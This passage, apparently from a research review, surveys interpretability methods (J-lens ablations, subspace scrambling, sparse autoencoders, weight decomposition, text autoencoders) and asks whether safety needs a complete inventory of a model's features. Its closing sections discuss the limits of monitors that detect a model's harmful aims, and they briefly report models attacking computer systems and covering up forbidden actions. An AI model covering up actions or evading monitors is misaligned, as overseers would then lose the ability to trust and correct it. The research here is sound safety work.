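Ablating a single concept can lead to the same kind of mistake. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes 63 prompts that hint at a concept, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating the J-lens vector for "France" in the earlier part of the J-space band barely changed the model's ability to name France. But when the model was supposed to name a different country, it named France about five times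 as often as before. Suppressing another country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect. Someone who tested only naming would have concluded that the "France" vector didn't matter in those layers.

### Mechanical reports of experience

The J-space looks most like a matter of style in an experiment on how models write about experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally uses sensory and emotional language. When Gurnee and colleagues applied their top-ten J-lens ablation in layers between 38% and 54% of the way through the model, it still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a detached, mechanical register.

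Opus 4.6 measured the change by answering three yes-or-no questions about the language of each reply, and its answers were averaged into a score. Over five prompts, the ablation greatly lowered this score in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Control edits of the same size, at the same layers and token positions, left it near its normal level. In Haiku 4.5, the ablation made the writing incoherent before it changed the tone. In the larger models too, ablating more vectors or later layers tended to damage coherence.

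The ablation caused a smaller drop than in the original test when the prompt was a direct question, such as what it is like to be the model right now. The drop was as severe as in the original test when the model described another person's experience, such as that of someone waiting by the phone for bad news. These descriptions stayed detailed but read more like logs of events. In a story-writing test, which Opus 4.6 graded for quality from 0 to 10, the ablation lowered quality only slightly, though it again reduced experiential language.

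These J-lens vectors may represent a register of writing. Story quality fell only slightly, which supports this interpretation, because a model that had lost much of its general ability would probably have written worse stories.

Alternatively, the ablation may remove content. During the normal narrations, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens tokens at 58% of the layers and positions examined, "thoughts" at 23% and "feeling" at 17%. These words were much less common among the model's likely next tokens, so the J-lens was not just picking up what the model was about to write. If a description of someone waiting by the phone leaves out the dread, it loses part of its meaning as well as its tone. A loss of content would also fit the ablation's effect on ordinary text, where the model's predictions stopped reflecting the topic of a medical paper.

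The story grades are not enough to choose between these readings. A short story can be good without the kind of hidden intermediate step that a two-hop question needs, and a single grade for overall craft may not reflect a loss of meaning. A better test would compare accuracy on two-hop questions with story quality under the same ablation, at the same layers. If accuracy stayed about the same while the tone changed, the register reading would be more convincing.

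The result also does not settle whether the model has experiences, and the paper takes no position on this. The ablation affects descriptions of other people in the same way, so it may just reduce a general tendency to write about feelings.

### Naming a language and writing in it

If the J-space held a model's style, changing its label for a language should change the language of the output. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages that never named the language they were written in. They swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with the vector for another language and gave the model four kinds of task. The results below are for a Spanish passage with a swap to French.

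| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Infer something from it, such as a famous author | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across all eight passages, reports and inferences changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed. The label appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in every task, so its presence didn't show whether the model was using it.

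Something other than the swapped label must determine the language when the model continues the text. Other directions are the obvious candidates. In Qwen, for example, steering along Srivastav's language axis changed the language of the output. But Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still attend to the intact activations in the passage, including any label for Spanish. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the label at the question to write Spanish, but it may still need the label in the passage.

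The line-wrapping experiment avoids this problem because the researchers made the swap at every token position. They gave the model passages with a fixed line width and replaced J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties. When they asked for the length of a line, the answer changed from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it changed from F to S. But when the model continued the passage, it broke the line in the same place as before the swap, and no numbers appeared in the readout. The pattern held across eleven passages.

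The count that controls the line breaks must therefore lie outside these J-lens vectors, perhaps on a curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Directions that carry this count might be purely stylistic if the model used them only to format lines. But the model also needs a count to answer the questions about length. If it uses the same directions for that, corrupting them would change both the layout and the answers. Whether the directions are stylistic would then depend on which later parts of the model read them.

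Register, tone and dialect gave similar results in individual examples. A model continued a passage written in British spelling with "colour", even though a label for the dialect appeared at few or no tokens in the passage. The label became common only when the model was asked to name the dialect.

Gurnee and colleagues also separated such labels from the properties they name by telling a model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The "python" label rose by several standard deviations, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, moved by at most about one standard deviation. Real Python code moved the probe much further. They found the same pattern for verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, using 24 texts for each property. The probe result doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe detects when it writes. Still, a researcher who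 ablated the J-lens vectors for "formal" or "British" could easily leave the style in place and conclude that style doesn't depend on particular directions.

### Scrambling parts of the residual stream

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* starts from the geometry of activations instead of from named styles. Guda first set aside the vocabulary vector of the token that a model was about to predict. From what was left, Guda took up to twelve directions along which prompts differed most and called the subspace they span D. The directions with the next greatest variance formed a second subspace, S. Everything else, over 99% of the dimensions in most models, went into a third, F.

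Guda then had ten instruction-tuned models continue 80 short openings, many of them from stories. Each time a model generated a token, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one subspace of the activations, about 70% of the way through the model's layers. The rotation preserves the length of the activation's component in that subspace but scrambles its direction.

| Subspace scrambled | Average position of the first changed token | Replies with a different task framing |
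|---|---|---|
| D | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| S | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| Random, 12 dimensions | 22.86 | 1.5% |

Given an opening about a scarred spacecraft, Llama 8B normally continued the story. With D scrambled, it first offered to continue the story and commented on the context. With S scrambled, it reproduced the first 31 tokens of its normal reply and then continued the scene differently. In 77.1% of replies with S scrambled, the model kept the original framing but changed the content. Few replies failed under either edit (6.1% for D and 4.0% for S).

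The edits to D and S probably differed in size, which could explain some of the difference in timing and framing. A random rotation typically makes the new component almost perpendicular to the old one, which moves the activation by about 1.4 times the component's length. If the component in D is three times as long as the one in S, scrambling D moves the activation three times as far. The difference in results therefore doesn't establish that D controls the format of a reply and S its content.

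Guda also found that the boundaries between the subspaces don't mark separate functions. Scrambling the part of F with the greatest variance had almost the same effect as scrambling S, with the first change at token 6.52 on average. Two models didn't fit the general pattern. In GPT-OSS 120B, scrambling S changed the first token more often than scrambling D did (36.2% of prompts versus 28.8%). In Mixtral, scrambling the high-variance part of F changed the framing about as often as scrambling S. Guda ran all these tests at one depth and doesn't consider the random subspace a completely clean control. The prompts had no right answers, so the results can't show whether scrambling D would leave a model's mathematics intact.

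One-time edits gave quite different results. When Guda rotated D once at an early layer, its component turned by more than 90 degrees. In the dense models, which use all their weights for every token, later layers had brought it back to within about one degree of its original direction by the second-to-last layer.

The most destructive rotation was in F, where each direction has little variance. Guda divided F into a nearly constant part and a part that changes during generation. Rotating the changing part at every step raised the failure rate from under 9% to 92.3%. These directions are better candidates for general computation than D or S, but because the model almost always fails under this rotation, the result doesn't identify which tasks depend on them.

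### The edit that stopped a model from looping

Repetition looks like a fault of style, but correcting it can transform a model's test scores. GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is the clearest example. The edit changed 0.016% of the weights, in the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19. Each block has a direction u, computed from repetitive and normal contexts. For 64 neurons in each block, the edit replaced the vector w that the neuron writes with

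w − 6(u·w)u

Subtracting the component once would have ablated it, but subtracting it six times leaves −5(u·w), so a neuron that pushed the activation towards u now pushes it away five times as strongly. *Tree-Ising* (2026) reports that a scan of how strongly each feed-forward block in the unedited model writes along the loop direction selects the same two layers, which suggests the model uses the direction without intervention.

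Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, rebuilt the edit and tried to find out what it improved. The edit raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.6% to 51.7%. An edit of the same form, with u replaced by the difference in means between looping and productive stretches of the model's answers, raised it to 27.4%. A two-way test based on accuracy alone would rule out u as a style direction.

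But the unedited model reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of its answers, usually because it was repeating itself. When it finished, it was right 98.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that turning off the model's written reasoning, with no change to its weights, raised accuracy to 48.6%, recovering 93% of the edit's gain. On 68 problems that the unedited model finished only some of the time, the answers it could complete only with the edit were right 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.5% for those it completed without the edit. On problems where the unedited model always looped, 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers were to problems that the unedited model could also solve under at least one of eight changes to how it generated text.

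On MATH-500, then, the edit mostly let the model finish answers that it could already work out. The effect was smaller on medical exam questions, where finishing was less useful. The unedited model was right on only 48.7% of the answers it finished there, and the edit raised its accuracy by 3.5 points. The explanation is also less complete for the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, where turning off the reasoning recovered only 56% of the gain.

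A change in the form of the output changed the score but had little effect on what the model could work out. The same thing happened in Srivastav's science test, where some steered replies contained no valid final answer.

A two-way test should therefore report how many answers a model completes as well as how many it gets right. Accuracy on completed answers isn't enough, because a model may finish only the easy problems. Comparing results on the same problems before and after the edit, as Yang and colleagues did with the 68 problems, reduces this bias. The loop direction still isn't a style direction under the definition used here, because a model that never finishes an answer hasn't kept its performance.

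### A comparison from vision models

In image recognition, researchers can match content and style much more closely than in language. Saha and colleagues used images of the same scenes rendered in different artistic styles. Every test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The researchers trained a transformation that divides a vision model's activations into a content subspace, a style subspace and a residual subspace for everything else.

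They then found each image's nearest neighbours within each subspace. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace, while neighbours in the content subspace shared its content 5.3 times as often as those in the style subspace. When the transformation could only rotate the activations, these ratios fell to 7.2 and 2.6. When it could only sort individual neurons into groups, both were close to 1. Most of the other kinds of vision model tested gave similar results, but ResNets represented style less clearly.

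When style and content directions aren't perpendicular, ordinary ablation of style also removes some content. Suppose style lies along s = (1, 0) and content along c = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation is 2s + c = (2.6, 0.8). Ablating s leaves (0, 0.8), whose component along c is 0.64 instead of 1. An edit that first separates the activation into 2s and c can remove 2s and leave c untouched. If language models are similar, some of the task damage from removing a style direction may come from the way researchers remove it.

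The vision results come from finding similar images, not from ablation, so they show that the two kinds of information can be separated but not that the model uses them separately. Saha and colleagues also divided language models' activations into subspaces for grammar and meaning, but they did not test how these subspaces affect the models' behaviour either.

They report that the residual subspace can also contain task-relevant information, but that this information appears to be shared or redundant. If language models have similar information, a two-way test that removes one direction at a time could miss it, as single ablations miss other redundant copies.

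## What would a complete inventory require?

A list of directions can account for most of a model's behaviour and still leave out some that matter, such as one that holds a spare copy of a fact or one that belongs to a mechanism only a rare prompt triggers. Before claiming that the list is complete, a researcher has to specify the model, inputs and layers it covers, and how small an effect must be to be left out.

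### Complete for what

Suppose a method rebuilds each activation h from the entries of an inventory, which gives ĥ and leaves the remainder r = h − ĥ. The inventory is complete for a model, a set of inputs X, certain layers and a tolerated error ε if

D(output without S and with r replaced by r′, output without S) ≤ ε

for every input in X and every set S of entries, including the empty set. D measures how far apart two outputs are, and r′ is the remainder from some other input in X. So corrupting the remainder must never make much difference, even after a researcher has removed some of the listed entries. The definition needs S because of spare copies. If the inventory lists one of two copies of a fact, corrupting the remainder has no effect until the listed copy is gone. Taking r′ from a real input limits the damage that the replacement value does by itself.

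Whether a list of directions counts as complete depends on the choice of inputs, layers and allowed error, ε. In Xu's study, most of the damage from removing the bottom band fell on a small share of the documents. The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers, so a J-space inventory can't be complete for the whole network. Even a small ε can allow rare but complete failures. If removing the unlisted directions made the model fail on one token in 10,000, and each failure added 10 nats to that token's loss, the average loss would rise by only 0.001 nats.

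The 8,192 axes of Llama 3.3 70B's residual stream satisfy the definition because they reconstruct every activation exactly, but they are useless as an inventory. Completeness is hard to achieve only when we also require that few entries are active at a time and that a person can say what each one does.

### Five tests

Nobody can try every set S, so in practice a researcher has to rely on a handful of cheaper tests.

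| Test | What failure reveals | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on activations rebuilt from the inventory alone | The model needs something in the remainder | Spare copies of listed content |
| Scramble the remainder | The remainder carries content that affects the output | Spare copies, while the listed copy is intact |
| Remove each entry and look for an effect on some input | The entry may be padding | Two listed copies, which both look like padding |
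| Remove entries jointly | Some members only matter together | Larger groups than the researcher tries |
| Repeat the search and compare the lists | Some entries depend on accidents of the search | A blind spot that both searches share |

The first two tests differ in what the model receives in place of the remainder. Rebuilding removes any constant in the remainder, as zero ablation does, while scrambling keeps it, as mean ablation does. If the remainder holds a second copy of a listed concept, rebuilding deletes the copy, but scrambling may give the model contradictory evidence. The J-space would probably fail the scrambling test on two-hop questions, since swapping the remainder alone changed 28% of the answers. Gurnee and colleagues never claimed the J-space was complete.

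Researchers can combine two of the tests to look for unlisted copies with fairly little compute. They remove one entry, then compare the model's output when the remainder is intact with its output when the remainder is scrambled. If the model performs well without the entry only when the remainder is intact, the remainder contains a backup. With 4,096 entries, this takes 4,096 comparisons per input.

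The fifth test can be misleading when the search method is stable. Recomputing the J-lens on a different sample of text would probably give nearly the same vectors, but it would still give none for "blackmail", because the vocabulary has no such token.

### What the tests cost

Backups among the candidates themselves are more expensive to find. With 4,096 candidates there are

4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560

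pairs. A laboratory that could test 100 pairs a second would need about 23 hours to try them all on one prompt, and 2.7 years for 1,000 prompts. There are 11.4 billion triples, which would take 3.6 years on a single prompt. Removing large groups at once saves time, but the model may then fail for reasons that have little to do with any one member.

A complete inventory would also require enough text to reveal rare directions. If a direction matters on a fraction p of tokens, the chance of sampling at least one such token in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, which is about three million tokens for a direction that matters on one token in a million. One example is hardly enough to work out what a direction does, and collecting 100 would take an average of 100 million tokens. Real text would take more, because a rare topic tends to fill one document and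 be absent from thousands of others.

If a model uses a direction on only one token in a million, it would still use it about a thousand times a day when processing a billion tokens a day. No amount of ordinary text will reveal a mechanism that responds only to a phrase an attacker has chosen.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a list

Sparse autoencoders are the most developed attempt at an inventory in which few entries are active at a time. An SAE computes

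f = σ(Eh + c)

ĥ = Wf + b

The matrix E turns the activation h into thousands of feature strengths, and σ sets most of them to zero. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest strengths. The columns of W are the listed directions, and ĥ is their sum, weighted by the remaining strengths, plus a constant b. Training adjusts E, W and b to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small on a large sample of activations. No one has to name a concept beforehand, which avoids one weakness of contrasts and probes.

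Researchers usually report two scores for an SAE. The fraction of variance unexplained is the average squared error of the rebuilt activations divided by the variance of the originals. Loss recovered compares the model's loss on rebuilt activations with its loss when zeros replace them. If the loss is normally 2.0 nats, 2.2 with rebuilt activations and 10 with zeros, the SAE has recovered 7.8 of 8 nats, or 97.5%. This percentage is high mainly because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much, and the remaining 0.2 nats still amount to a 22% increase in perplexity.

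Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error has a lot of structure in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe on the activation explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. A linear map from the activation could also predict about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. So the SAEs were largely failing to learn whole subspaces.

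Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly struggled with the same tokens as smaller ones. The nonlinear error, which is the part that no linear map could predict, stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, at least in the middle layers and at a fixed number of active features. If that trend continued, enlarging the SAE would never bring the total error to zero. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the nonlinear error and got worse reconstructions and less interpretable features, which suggests that it doesn't simply consist of features that a larger SAE would capture. The nonlinear error still raised the model's loss in proportion to the size of the error.

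### One large component and the error it hides

More recent SAEs report much smaller errors, but some of the improvement is an illusion. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, published in November, trace the problem to the very long vectors behind the attention sinks that Cancedda studied. In the middle layers of many models, these vectors put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, then

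total error = w × (error along it) + (1 − w) × (error in the rest)

where each error is a fraction of the variance in question. SAEs rebuild the large component almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the error in the rest is about 1/(1 − w) times the total. With w = 0.9, a total error of 2% hides an error of about 20% in everything else. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance and missed 33.0% of what lay outside the large component. Across their models, standard SAEs with 64 active features missed 12–33% of it.

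The ratio of the error outside the large component to the reported total error varies across published SAE collections. It was typically 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2 and nearly 1 for Llama Scope and the original Gemma Scope. For Qwen Scope it was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. Qwen Scope's developers had removed such activations from the training data.

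The large component also distorts ablation results. Suppose it points along (1, 0) and an activation is (10, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with strength 10 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 8.33, because their second entries cancel. Training a TopK SAE does not favor the first solution as long as the SAE stays within its limit of k features. If a researcher ablates one of the pair, the rebuilt activation becomes (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67). The damage from the second entry comes from how the SAE split the component, and the model itself may have no feature along either of the two directions.

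Delisle and Tan found this on a large scale. In five models, they trained several SAEs that differed only in their random starting point, ranked the features by how much ablating each one raised the loss, and looked for matches to the top 50 in another run. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. In the four models they checked, removing only the part of a top feature outside the large component reproduced 88–100% of the damage, as one would expect if ablation had upset a cancellation.

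A simple fix is to penalise total strength. In the toy example, this favours the single feature, which needs a total strength of 10, over the pair, which needs 16.7. In GPT-2, adding the penalty raised the share of top features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9% and hardly changed the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan's main method instead removes the large component before training and adds it back afterwards. With this method, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The Qwen SAE's error outside the component fell by about a third, but roughly 22% remained unexplained.

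Using the original rankings to decide which features matter would mostly have selected artefacts. Delisle and Tan tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by patching five features from the top 50. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen2.5 7B. Excluding features aligned with the large component from the ranking raised the success rate to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% respectively, so even the corrected rankings were often poor.

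### Running the search twice

Even after this correction, the lists as a whole don't agree. Between 44% and 68% of all active features had a match in a second run, even though a match only required a cosine similarity of 0.7. That threshold is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but it allows two matched vectors to be 46 degrees apart, so ablating one could leave half of a signal along the other, as in Nanda's example. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a stricter criterion, under which the vectors that detect a feature must match as well as those that write it.

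Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples, then multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. If two searches each return 4,096 features and share 2,048, this method gives an estimate of 4,096 × 4,096 / 2,048 = 8,192 features, so each list would contain half of them. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the common features, and too high if many of the unmatched ones are artefacts. The features in Delisle and Tan's top 50 show that artefacts are a real possibility.

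The unmatched features may also be different descriptions of the same subspace. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that don't recur individually still span subspaces that do. Two runs might describe the same plane with different pairs of vectors. Researchers could then agree to list the subspace instead of the features, much as they can list the six dimensions around the curve for character counts without naming six concepts.

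The same work found that the stable features contain most of what the model needs for its predictions, and that the unstable ones mostly respond to rare words or spellings and have little effect individually. This doesn't conflict with the unstable top 50, because the problem Delisle and Tan found mainly affects the very top of the ranking. Over all features, they found a weak positive correlation between importance and stability. But a feature with a spare copy would also have little effect individually, and an inventory for safety would most need to include features with rare triggers.

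A list can also change when the text does. In Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, the question was whether features add up as the linear picture implies. A shovel is still a shovel when it is yellow, so changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" should add features at the word "shovel" without switching any off. They built 200 such sequences with up to five adjectives and measured

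lost share = (features active for the noun alone that switch off) / (features active for the noun alone)

SAEs trained on artificial data with known features could add new features while keeping the old ones active. In real models, Bolik and colleagues found that adjectives switched off features that should have stayed on, and that the changes corresponded poorly to human judgements of how much the meaning had changed. TopK SAEs can't pass this test because they limit the number of active features, so once the limit is reached, a new feature has to replace an old one. When other SAEs fail, either the list of features or the assumption that features are fixed directions may be wrong. The model may represent the shovel in "yellow shovel" differently from a shovel on its own, as those who doubt fixed directions would expect.

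### A theory under which the list exists

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that one correct list of directions exists. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, with non-negative strengths. They also assume that the directions are different enough for the strengths to be recoverable, and that text covers a wide variety of combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other exact list can use fewer entries per activation, and that any shorter list must use at least 2K entries for some activations.

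Their informal example is someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk work better overall, and the proof shows something similar about directions.

A second theorem, for lists that are too short, predicts that an SAE with suitable sparsity finds the most common true features first, and that a larger one keeps them and adds rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, while the overlap for principal component analysis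 was usually zero and never above 15%.

Earlier work found that a broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. The theory also predicts that the broad feature, if it is real, will return in an even larger SAE. In hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes, both broad and narrow features were easiest to find at the two largest SAE sizes, and some broad features disappeared and then came back.

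This is better evidence for a stable list than anything from repeated runs of one SAE, but it is weaker than the theorem. The uniqueness proof requires an exact decomposition, and real SAEs leave an error that Engels and colleagues found to be structured. The evidence also comes from embedding models, which don't write text, and matching features between lists doesn't show that a model uses them. Even if the theory is right, the rarest features come last. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on five million tokens, in which a feature active on one token in a million would appear about five times, so a larger list wouldn't help much without far more text.

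### Listing parts of the weights

Some researchers have tried to list parts of a model's weights instead of directions in its activations, because the weights are finite and don't depend on which text a researcher samples. In January 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of components. It trains the components to be simple and uses as few as possible on any one input. Since the components must add up to the original weights, the decomposition can't leave out a difficult part.

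A second version, which Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published later that year, splits each weight matrix into pieces that read one direction and write another. A small extra network estimates each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. During training, the method multiplies every piece by a random number between its g and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. It therefore ablates many supposedly unimportant pieces at once, to different degrees each time.

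This comes close to the joint-removal test. If two pieces are copies of each other, they can't both have an importance of 0, because the random numbers would sometimes weaken both at once and change the output. Training favours giving one of them an importance of 0, because it rewards using few pieces. That spare copy would still be on the list, marked as unimportant on inputs where the model uses the first copy.

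Both teams tested their methods on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith extended the second method to small transformers, including GPT-2 small, where they found pieces related to concepts such as golf and basketball. These results are still far from a complete decomposition of a large model.

A researcher with a complete list of directions would still have to work out which connections between them the model uses. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even a perfect set of features would have to interact through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. Suppose one feature writes along (1, 0) and an unrelated one reads along (0.6, 0.8). The weights then connect them with a strength of 0.6, although the connection may not help the model. In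 Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections join features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

Neurons are another ready-made list. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A neuron can add its vector with a positive or a negative sign, and each sign counts as one pole.) The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. The model has about 1.6 million feed-forward neurons, so even 2% of them is more than 30,000.

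Critics of the essay give a very different number. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The two figures probably measure different things. Knowing that a neuron responds to the Titanic is enough to label it, but not to predict what thousands of neurons will do together on a new prompt. An inventory that labeled every neuron would be readable and would trivially pass the rebuilding test, but a safety claim would require predicting how the neurons behave together.

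### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in text instead of using a list of directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The first copy gets more reward when the reconstruction is better.

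A text description can combine ordinary words to express an unusual idea, while an SAE can only describe an activation as a sum of the features on its list, which may not include one for that idea. But a text has no entries to remove one by one, so most of the five tests don't apply to it. The rebuilding test does, and in Anthropic's versions the text accounted for 60–80% of the variance. Readers can't tell from the text what the missing 20–40% contains.

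A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a king who does not appear in a passage about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They also tested whether the model used the information in a description. They took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations as it wrote a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit", and changed the rabbit references to mouse references. They then turned both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. It switched to a mouse rhyme about half the time.

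These tools have already been useful for auditing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. To find this fault, they needed only one true explanation that they could check independently, and a complete inventory would have added little.

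### Whether safety needs completeness

The case for a complete inventory rests on claims of the form "this model has no mechanism that does X", which a single missing direction can make false. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to a "highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding against the recent shift towards more practical work, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on.

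Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An incomplete check, such as looking only at test scores, could miss this because a fall in scores would have suggested that the knowledge was gone. But they found the problem by examining only neurons, without a complete account of the model, so the example also supports using partial tools.

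The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards tools that explain models only partially. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and Anthropic's followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable parts and explain how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it.

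Part of the reason is urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it did so. Investigators can learn a lot from partial evidence if they can confirm it in other ways.

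When a partial tool finds nothing, a problem becomes less likely but isn't ruled out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some harmful aim, and a monitor would detect that aim 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would detect the aim only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Researchers can measure the detection rate for aims they have trained into a model, but they have to assume that the rate carries over to aims that arose on their own. Lindsey's team doesn't consider its tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

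A researcher who needs to rule something out may not need an inventory of the whole model, though. The definition of completeness allows a narrow set of inputs and measure of output, such as honesty in progress reports. Gurnee and colleagues' list of J-lens vectors accounted for nearly all of what training had changed in that case, but their list for the role-plays did not. A claim this narrow can be tested, but it has to be retested for each behaviour and after each round of training.
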